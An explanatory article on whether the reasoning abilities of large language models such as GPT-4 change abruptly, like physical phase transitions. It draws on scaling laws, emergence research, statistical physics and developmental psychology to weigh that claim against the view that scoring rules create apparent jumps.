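# Phase changes in the reasoning of large language models, and what counts as general intelligence in people and machines

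## The claim about GPT-4 and the terms needed to judge it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a computer program that produces text by predicting one word after another. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Nine days later Microsoft Research, part of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, began *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast series about GPT-4 and similar models. In the introduction, Microsoft Research described dramatic improvements in reasoning and problem-solving, and added, "This marks a phase change for artificial intelligence."

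In physics, a phase change is an abrupt change in the kind of behaviour a system shows as some quantity varies gradually. Water, for example, cools degree by degree and freezes at 0°C. Researchers have disputed whether the reasoning of language models changed abruptly in this way, or whether it improved steadily and people noticed late. They also dispute whether such a model has general intelligence, and what that phrase can mean if people and machines have to meet the same standard.

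### What the Microsoft researchers said

The host, the AI scientist Ashley Llorens, said that GPT-4 and its successors "represent a phase change in the decades-long pursuit of artificial intelligence". He interviewed three colleagues in episodes of 23 March, 30 March and 13 April 2023, and Microsoft Research was still publishing the "phase change" sentence above a new episode that September.

The three guests were well informed about GPT-4 but not impartial. All of them had worked with it before the public could, and few people outside OpenAI could check what they reported. Microsoft was also building the model into its products, including the Bing search engine, and its researchers helped with that work.

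Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research and had just published the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" with colleagues, made the strongest claim. He considered all earlier AI systems narrow and GPT-4 the first that deserved to be called intelligent. He called a system generally intelligent if it could take up any topic, reason about it, use tools, and interact with people and with an environment. He accepted Llorens' label of "lowercase" AGI (artificial general intelligence) for this. He did not grant it the capital letters because GPT-4 kept no memory from one session to the next and could not easily be taught a new concept without retraining. He rejected two other common requirements, that a general intelligence cope with every environment and that it act optimally, because people do neither.

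Bubeck attributed the new abilities to scale. He said that new properties appear suddenly as a network and its data grow, and cited a Google experiment with models of roughly 8, 60 and 500 billion parameters. The smallest could do a little arithmetic, the middle one could translate, and the largest could explain jokes. For GPT-4, he guessed that OpenAI's data were so varied that only intelligence could make sense of them all, but he thought this hypothesis might take years or decades to check. He also acknowledged failures. When asked which single digit to change in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 to reach a different total, GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and then wrote justifications for the wrong answer.

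Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, had been studying GPT-4 for more than half a year. In the episode that Microsoft Research (2023) devoted to him, he recalled an early demonstration in which Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave the model questions from the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American school pupils, and it earned the top mark. Lee was startled when Brockman then asked for explanations and the replies used the word "because", ruling out options by cause and effect. Lee had thought of machine learning tools as "correlation machines". He asked his neighbour, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, where the causal analysis was coming from, and Horvitz did not know. The story is weak evidence for a new kind of reasoning, since an explanation that a model writes after answering may not describe how it reached the answer. Lee also spoke of a "transition", but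 he meant a technology's move from research labs into everyday infrastructure, as had happened with 3D graphics and operating systems, rather than a change in how models reason.

Ece Kamar, deputy director of the company's Redmond lab, was the only guest to use the physicist's term herself, twice calling GPT-4 a phase transition in her episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*. To her colleagues, earlier large models had seemed to repeat patterns from the internet. She said GPT-4 could combine information into ideas that might be new and reason over several steps, although "it's not a planner yet". She expected these capabilities to keep growing, so she saw the transition as unfinished. She also applied the term to the change in how developers instruct models, from supplying labelled examples to writing in plain language.

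All three compared GPT-4 with what they remembered of its predecessors. None identified a break between it and a series of similar models.

### How a language model learns, and how people measure it

A language model starts out as a neural network whose parameters are random numbers. During training, a program feeds the network passages of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how poor the prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 2.3 if it was one tenth. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out which way to nudge each parameter to lower the loss a little, and the program repeats this over enormous amounts of text. The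 network picks up facts and grammar from this process rather than from rules written by hand. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, engineers specify how the network learns and find out afterwards what it can do.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the parameters based on people's judgements of the model's answers. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Scale refers more loosely to the number of parameters, the quantity of data and the compute, which usually grow together.

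Loss falls with scale in a very regular way, and a formula for the fall is a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers that OpenAI fitted to smaller models. The exponent b is negative. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute one spent, because text is never perfectly predictable. Suppose b were −0.05. Every tenfold increase in compute would then multiply the part of the loss above c by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and so remove some 11% of it, for a tiny model and a huge one alike. The curve has no kink anywhere. OpenAI fitted one to models with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, shortly after GPT-4's own training had begun, and it predicted the final loss accurately.

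GPT-4's loss matched a prediction OpenAI had made in advance, which complicates a simple reading of the Microsoft claim. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But this prediction covered only problems that the smaller models solved at least once in many tries, and it left out the 15 hardest problems. If small models lack an ability completely, there is nothing to extrapolate from. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so it can fall smoothly while a skill that affects only a few of them changes sharply. Outsiders could do little to settle the question because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

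People mostly track models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The same answers can produce a very different curve under exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, than under a rule that gives partial credit. Another problem is contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large suite of tests, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training set, and it left those results out. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 could even produce the secret code that the makers of BIG-bench had planted to detect contamination.

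In chain-of-thought answering, a model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a result, often because the user has told it to "think step by step". A model produces each token from all the text so far, including its own, so it can use the steps it has already written to produce the next ones. For example, once it has written 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can more easily produce 408 as the answer to 17 × 24. CSET notes that telling models to think step by step can make them much better at mathematics with no further training.

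This makes some comparisons hard to interpret. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions, OpenAI reported 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5. But it listed chain-of-thought prompting only for GPT-4, and it had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. It is unclear how much of the 35-point gap is due to GPT-4 being a better model.

### From GPT-3 to the models of late 2026

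OpenAI later trained models to work in steps without being told to. A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and GPT-4 followed in 2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024; *Deprecations*, the company's list of models due for withdrawal, dates the full version to 17 December. GPT-5, which could answer at once or reason for longer depending on the request, came out on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 under the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

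The three latest releases came that autumn. Google announced Gemini 4 at the end of September, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the company's strongest version of it in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Rojas (2026) reported the release of GPT-6.2 on 17 November in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

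OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, a date Engadget reported in *OpenAI prepares to send GPT-4 out to pasture*, and ended developers' access to it on 23 October 2026. OpenAI also plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to its published schedule.

Models have also passed at least one of the limits that Bubeck described in 2023. He said then that a model would leave no ambiguity if it produced new knowledge, such as proofs of theorems that people did not know how to prove, and that GPT-4 could not do this. 9to5Mac reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time it launched. Llorens's claim covered later models as well as GPT-4, so their record is also evidence for or against it.

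### Three claims in one phrase

The Microsoft researchers' term "phase change" combines three claims: that the gains were sudden, that the new ability differs in kind from the old, and that it is general. Bubeck made all three. Kamar spoke mainly about a difference in kind and how general-purpose GPT-4 was, and much less about suddenness. Each claim can be true without the others, so refuting one does not refute the rest.

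Three-digit addition, a narrow skill, is a much-cited case of a sudden gain. Language models could hardly do it until they reached a certain scale, and then, as CSET recounts, their scores jumped. When researchers at Stanford gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement was smooth, which is no sign that the larger models were doing anything of a new kind. The jump is still real for anyone who needs the correct sum. Testing whether a gain is sudden requires models of graded sizes and more than one way of scoring them.

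Bubeck described an experiment from a Microsoft project called Lego that illustrates a difference in kind. The researchers trained one network on systems of linear equations and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Both networks could solve systems with three unknowns, as in their training, but only the one trained on the mixed data could also solve systems with four or five. It had apparently learned something like a method rather than a single case, though Bubeck gave no scores. The ability is limited to school algebra, so it is not general. The experiment also involves no jump, since it varied the training data and not the network's size.

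Generality can develop gradually, since models tend to get better at many tasks at once as their loss falls. If each model in a series answered a few more questions than the last in every one of MMLU's 57 subjects, the final model would have very broad ability without any sudden jump or new way of working. Whether that breadth would amount to general intelligence depends on the standard used, and the same standard has to apply to a person who knows a great deal of law and no chemistry.

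## What a phase change is in theory

Physicists describe a phase change with two quantities. The control parameter is what an experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter measures the structure that forms or breaks up, such as the alignment of the atoms in a magnet. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes two types of phase change. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. In a continuous transition, it doesn't jump, but the way it varies with the control parameter still changes abruptly at one exact point.

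### A magnet near its critical temperature

A magnet loses its magnetisation above a critical temperature, Tc. The Ising model, the simplest account of this, treats each atom as a "spin" with the value +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, and heat tends to scramble them. The order parameter m is the average of all the spins, so it is 0 when they are scrambled and 1 or −1 when they all line up.

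Calculating the effect of every spin on every other is very hard. Mean-field theory avoids the problem by replacing each spin's neighbours with the average spin. With no outside magnetic field, this gives

m = tanh(m·Tc/T)

where T is the temperature and tanh is an S-shaped function that is nearly equal to its input close to zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The average appears on both sides because each spin responds to it and also contributes to it.

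Suppose the temperature is 1% above Tc and a chance fluctuation makes m equal to 0.1. The right-hand side is then tanh(0.0990), or 0.0987. Because this is less than 0.1, the alignment weakens, and repeating the calculation takes m down to zero. At 1% below Tc the right-hand side is tanh(0.1010), or 0.1007, so the alignment strengthens until m settles at about 0.17. The settled value is about 0.53 at 10% below Tc and 0.96 at half of Tc. The Cambridge lecture notes *From Spins to Fields* give the approximation m ≈ √(3(Tc − T)/T) just below Tc, so the curve of m against temperature is vertical where it leaves zero. The same equation holds on both sides of Tc, and no new force appears there.

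Strictly speaking, this break exists only in an infinite magnet. Physicists derive a magnet's properties from a sum with one smooth term for each possible arrangement of its spins, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. Kadanoff describes how the curve gets steeper as the number of spins grows, until a casual observer would call the change sudden. The rounding of the curve would be easy to see in a small magnet, but an ordinary magnet has something like 10^23 atoms, so the rounding is too slight to measure.

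The mean-field equation wrongly predicts a sharp transition in systems of any size, which Kadanoff calls "a grave failure". It also predicts one for a single line of spins, where Ising had found none. A simplified theory can therefore contain a phase change that the real system lacks, and the theories of learning below are all heavily simplified.

### "More is different"

The slogan that researchers often quote about large models, *More Is Different*, is the title of a paper by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, including minds, but rejected the idea that scientists could therefore work upwards from those laws to everything else. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary". He used broken symmetry to explain how a difference of quantity becomes one of quality.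 In the magnet, for example, the equation is symmetric between up and down, but below Tc the spins must settle on one of the two.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to applying this idea to jumps in test scores. In their reading, "different" refers to a new and simpler description, which need not appear abruptly. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and bulk motion without following individual molecules. By their standard, a language model shows emergence only if the network has formed simplified internal variables, uses them to do the task, and can be understood through them without reference to individual parameters.

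They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organisation appears as the system grows; the system goes through a critical change; it compresses information and uses the compressed form; it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities; and it applies what it learns for one task to others. Scores can jump without any of these. For example, a program that is complete except for its last loop fails every test until a programmer adds the loop, and then it passes.

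Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT as a possible case. Its makers trained a network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. But other researchers concluded that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

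They also point out that a network's order comes from a different source than a magnet's. Atoms are simple and nearly identical, and nobody sets them one by one. Training adjusts each parameter to fit text that people wrote, so a network might acquire an ability piece by piece from the data, much as if someone had programmed it in.

This standard helps judge whether a new ability differs in kind, but is of little help in judging whether it appeared suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues go further and reserve the word "intelligence" for doing more with less, as a mathematician does with a few ideas that carry over from one problem to another. A calculator has many abilities but is not intelligent in this sense. Because the criterion concerns how a system reaches its answers, no list of solved problems can show that a system meets it.

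### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

GPT-4's loss followed a smooth curve that OpenAI had fitted in advance. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how such a curve could hide a great many sudden changes. They make three assumptions:

- Predicting text breaks down into separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it.
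- Some quanta are useful more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The usefulness follows a power law. The k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

With α = 0.4, for example, the hundredth quantum is about 630 times rarer than the first, because 100^1.4 is about 630.

Now take a network that has learned the first n quanta. Its loss is low on the predictions that need those quanta and high on the rest. The rest make up a share that one gets by adding k^−(α+1) over every k greater than n, and this sum is roughly proportional to n^−α. The average loss is therefore

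L(n) ≈ L∞ + A·n^−α

where L∞ is the loss of a network that has every quantum and A is a constant. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and loss falls as a power of size. A similar argument works for data. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, the hundredth one requires about 630 times as much data as the first. Each skill has its own threshold, and the total shows no kink at any of them.

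Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to say whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. As the researchers enlarged the network or the training set, the network learned one subtask after another, roughly in order of frequency and each fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell along a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that text has the same structure, since the researchers had built the separate skills into the problem.

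The evidence from real language models is much less clear. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models of different sizes. Loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.083, so a tenfold increase in parameters removed some 17% of the reducible loss. The largest model they tested did not fit the curve. For some individual tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by supposing that most predictions depend on several quanta, but they acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run at each size, so even the sharp drops could be noise.

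They also tried to find the quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they worked out how each would change the model's parameters in training, and grouped tokens with similar effects. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, where the theory implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but would also fit quite a few others.

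Later work has kept the idea of quanta and changed the details. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The same paper's alternative, the Domino model, assumes that a network learns skills one after another at an even pace. This makes the exponents for parameters and training equal, which seems closer to published results, though the model fails in other cases. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to derive a scaling law for training on limited text. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

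If the quantization model is right, a larger network goes through many tiny phase changes, and there is no reason to expect a single big one. Scores on a wide range of reasoning tests could improve together only if the tests depended on the same quantum, or on several quanta close together in the order of learning.

### Structures that many tasks share

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied a case of this kind in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They call an ability emergent if performance rises non-linearly on several tasks at once, and the rise coincides with the network learning a structure in the data that those tasks need. The order parameter is a measure of that structure.

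The experiment used an invented language with a grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A sentence may combine an entity only with properties from its own class, much as "walk" in English can describe a man but not a telephone. The researchers trained a small GPT-style network to produce sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words.

After about 100 training steps, the network was producing grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to perfect. Its scores on unscrambling and building sentences rose suddenly soon afterwards. Later, it began to match entities with descriptive properties it had never seen them with. Its accuracy at matching descriptive properties reached 30–35%, while memorised pairs could account for at most 20%.

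To explain this last stage, Lubana and colleagues used percolation theory, the study of how scattered links join into a connected whole. A diagram can show the links as lines between each entity and the properties that occur with it in the training text. The text may link "man" with "walk" and "stoic", but "lawyer" only with "walk". A path then runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so the network could infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. When there are few lines, the diagram consists of small, separate groups, and most such inferences are impossible. Past a threshold number of lines, one group includes a large share of the diagram.

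For E entities and K properties, the threshold is about √(E·K) lines. A class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, and the large island starts to form when only about 400 of them have a line. The island's size grows from zero without a jump, so this is a continuous transition like the magnet's.

The theory also predicts that the number of training steps before the change grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should take twice as many steps. This held for descriptive properties. For unscrambling, the number of steps grew with the power 3/2 instead, so four times as many properties would take eight times as many steps, and the researchers could not explain why. Still, they had an order parameter, a threshold and a partly successful prediction of how the threshold would move, which is much more than most claims of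 emergence have. The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers wrote the grammar and the classes themselves. Nobody has a comparable diagram for English, or a list of the structures that reasoning requires.

### Three reasons for a jump

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, distinguishes three possible causes of a jump on a graph.

Scoring by exact match can make gradual improvement look like a leap, as with three-digit addition, because a small gain in accuracy per token can make a large difference to how often a long answer is entirely correct. If results on easy questions get worse while those on hard ones get better, the average score can also stay flat for a time and then seem to jump. Examples in the prompt may also account for part of an apparent ability.

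Another is a finite-size transition, the rounded version of a break that would be exact in an infinite system. Zhao uses a standard formula from physics for the curve near the threshold:

A(λ) ≈ F((λ − λc)·s^(1/ν))

Here A is the score, λ the control parameter, λc its critical value, s the size of the system, F a fixed curve and ν a constant. If ν were 2, a system 100 times as large would have a transition one tenth as wide. Researchers can test the formula by measuring systems of several sizes and rescaling the results, which should then fall on a single curve.

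The formula needs two separate quantities, the size of the system and a variable that can change while the size stays fixed. A physicist varies the temperature of a magnet with a fixed number of atoms, then repeats the experiment with more atoms. Most graphs of language models do not separate the two quantities. On a plot of scores against model size, size has to represent both. Krakauer and colleagues add that "scale" covers a mass of interdependent text and parameters, so it is not really a single quantity as a magnet's temperature is. A finite-size test on a language model would have to vary something other than size, such as the share of relevant examples in the training data, at each of several model sizes.

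The remaining possibility is that a new mechanism has formed inside the network. Zhao would accept this if researchers could identify the mechanism, remove the ability by disabling it, and bring the ability back by restoring it. More than one of the three explanations can be true at once, since a real mechanism may form gradually and still cause a sudden jump in exact-match scores. Much of the chapter sets out research still to be done. The formula's constants remain unproven for attention-based networks, which include today's language models, except in simplified cases.

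### Stage transitions in children

Developmental psychologists had the same difficulty with people. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages, and one of his best-known tests concerns conservation. An adult pours water from one of two identical glasses into a taller, thinner glass and asks whether both glasses still hold the same amount. Young children tend to say that the tall glass has more, while older children know that pouring makes no difference. Average scores at each age cannot show whether a child's answer changes suddenly or gradually, because the average would rise smoothly even if every child switched overnight but at a different age.

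In *Stagewise Cognitive Development* (1992), the psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar took their criteria from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about how stable states appear and vanish as conditions change smoothly. They used its "cusp" model, in which the stable states are the low points of the curve

V(x) = x⁴/4 − b·x²/2 − a·x

For conservation, x is the child's response, and the researchers related the controls a and b to the child's cognitive capacity and to how misleading the glasses look. *From Spins to Fields* shows that a magnet near Tc follows an equation of the same form. For the magnet, x is the magnetisation, a is the external magnetic field, and b depends on how far the temperature is below Tc.

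When b is 1, the curve has two low points if a is between about −0.385 and 0.385. If a rises slowly from a large negative value, the system stays in the left-hand low point until a reaches 0.385. That low point then disappears, and x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. If a falls again, x does not jump back until a reaches −0.385, a lag called hysteresis.

The other signs follow from the same curve. While both low points exist, a group of children should form two clusters with few in between. Close to a jump, the system's low point is shallow, so the system recovers slowly when disturbed. When b is negative, the curve has only one low point and none of these signs appear, however quickly x changes, so a growth spurt alone is not evidence of a stage transition.

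Researchers found good evidence for some of the signs in children. On conservation tests, most children failed nearly everything or passed nearly everything, and repeated tests of schoolchildren showed abrupt jumps in individual children. The evidence for hysteresis and slow recovery was much weaker. This matters because clusters and jumps can come from the test itself. If all the questions are equally hard, a slight gain in understanding can take a child from failing them all to passing them all. A scoring threshold cannot produce hysteresis, because it lies in the same place in both directions.

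### What a claim about a model would have to show

Applied to a language model, these theories suggest the following tests for a claimed phase change:

1. The researchers name a control parameter and an order parameter in advance, and vary only the control parameter.
2. The break survives a change of scoring rule and separate plots for easy and hard questions. The new rule also has to suit the task. Lubana and colleagues note that a digit-by-digit measure gives 22 and 11 the same error as answers to 10 + 11, although 22 is much closer.
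3. There are enough closely spaced measurements, and enough runs with different random seeds, to tell a break from noise.
4. The transition gets narrower in larger systems, in the way that finite-size scaling implies.
5. Tasks that need the proposed structure improve together, and unrelated tasks do not.
6. The researchers find the structure inside the network, and disabling it removes the ability.
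7. If the claim is of a first-order transition, there are two clusters of results and the switch happens at different points going up and coming down.

The first four are enough to support a claim that the ability appeared suddenly, but a claim that it differs in kind rests mainly on the fifth and sixth. The seventh does not apply to continuous transitions, so its absence would not rule out a phase change of that kind.

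Theory cannot settle whether any actual model undergoes a phase change. The quantization model and a wholly gradual process can both produce the same smooth loss curve, so the curve cannot show which one occurred. No one can yet calculate the scale at which a model will acquire a particular kind of reasoning. Even in a language that researchers designed, percolation theory correctly predicted how the threshold would move for one ability but not for another.

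## Test scores plotted against model size

Much of the case for sudden change comes from graphs that plot language models' test scores against their number of parameters or training compute. The models all take the same test and differ mainly in size. On many tests the scores rise steadily, but on others they stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these flat-then-steep curves, mostly from earlier work, and proposed a definition of emergence that researchers still dispute. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, which they took to mean that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They also called the change a phase transition, by which they meant only a dramatic change that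 nobody could have foreseen from the smaller systems. The definition in physics is much stricter.

### The curves

Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most cases they had no extra training for the task. The prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new question, a method called few-shot prompting.

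One BIG-bench task consists of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored almost nothing over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA's score jumped at 68 billion. Only the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could do sums with four or five digits. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

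A flat curve does not prove that larger models will fail too. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design. But PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without such a change.

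For each series, the table shows the last model that failed and the first that succeeded. The final column is calculated from the training compute that Wei and colleagues list for each model.

| Test | Series | Last failure (billion parameters) | First success (billion parameters) | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 | 13 | 1.9 times |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 | 68 | 5 times |
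| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 | 540 | 9 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 | 175 | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 | 280 | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 | 70 | 66 times |

Only the GPT-3 arithmetic result has two models of similar size on either side of the jump. The Gopher series has no models between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so its graph would look the same whether scores rose steadily or suddenly over that range.

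The threshold for an ability can also differ between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near chance, but a smaller PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better with less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture could explain this.

Some of the examples given by Wei and colleagues concern reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting gave better results than asking for the answer alone only once models reached around 10^23 arithmetic operations in training, or roughly 100 billion parameters. But when they sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, reasoning as a whole did not stand out. The labels with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. The share was not particularly high for logical and causal reasoning,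 and it was fairly low for arithmetic and mathematics. If reasoning as a whole had changed at some scale, one would expect a clearer pattern.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the choice of scoring rule accounts for many of these jumps. They start from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. As an illustration, they suppose that a model with N parameters has a loss per token of

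loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. By the definition of loss, the probability of the right token is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it approaches 1 without any break. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the test uses exact match. If mistakes at different positions are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

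| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose each test question takes ten independent steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 accuracy per step cuts its average errors per question from five to two, but its score rises by only 11 points. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another one and a half errors and adds 49 points. A small test can hide the early progress completely, because a model at 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right and would probably score zero on 100 questions.

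The independence assumption is false. In an addition problem, for example, a forgotten carry can make more than one digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false, and use the formula only to show the general shape of the curve.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer is often a single token. The usual scoring rule gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and zero otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.10 to 0.49 leaves the score at zero, while a further rise to 0.51 brings it to full marks.

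### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores for long answers jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

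Their next test covered BIG-bench as a whole. If models gained abilities suddenly, the jumps should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% came from two metrics, exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule. BIG-bench often scored a task by several metrics, which counts against the explanation that nearly all the tasks used only those two. The jumps in LaMDA's scores on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers rescored its available outputs with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

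Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

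BIG-bench also produces so many curves that a few would probably seem to jump by chance. It has at least 220 tasks, dozens of metrics and about ten model families, which together give tens of thousands of curves.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private.

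### What the critique leaves standing

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that many practical and political questions depend on all-or-nothing measures. This is a good reason to care about thresholds, but it does not show that the model changed in kind. All-or-nothing scoring may also explain some of the Microsoft researchers' surprise. If a problem takes ten steps and a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from about 60% to 90%, which a user could easily take for a new ability.

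Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They looked at six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, and found that the loss on the right answers had been improving even while the scores stayed flat. This supports the idea that scores hide progress. However, on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss began to improve faster when the score jumped. The jumps also remained under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text.

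Schaeffer and colleagues answered that BLEU and ROUGE are not smooth either. BLEU can score an answer zero if it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and in their simulations ROUGE fell steeply when the per-token error rate rose from 5% to 10%. So partial credit does not by itself rule out an effect of scoring.

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues provided the most thorough evidence for this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy after roughly every 43 billion tokens, and gave each copy 12 tests. They plotted the scores against the model's loss instead of its size.

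Models with equal losses scored about equally well, whether they were small with long training or large with short training. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, all the models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics questions of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The test format probably doesn't explain the difference, because RACE, on which scores improved from the start, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with examples in the prompt.

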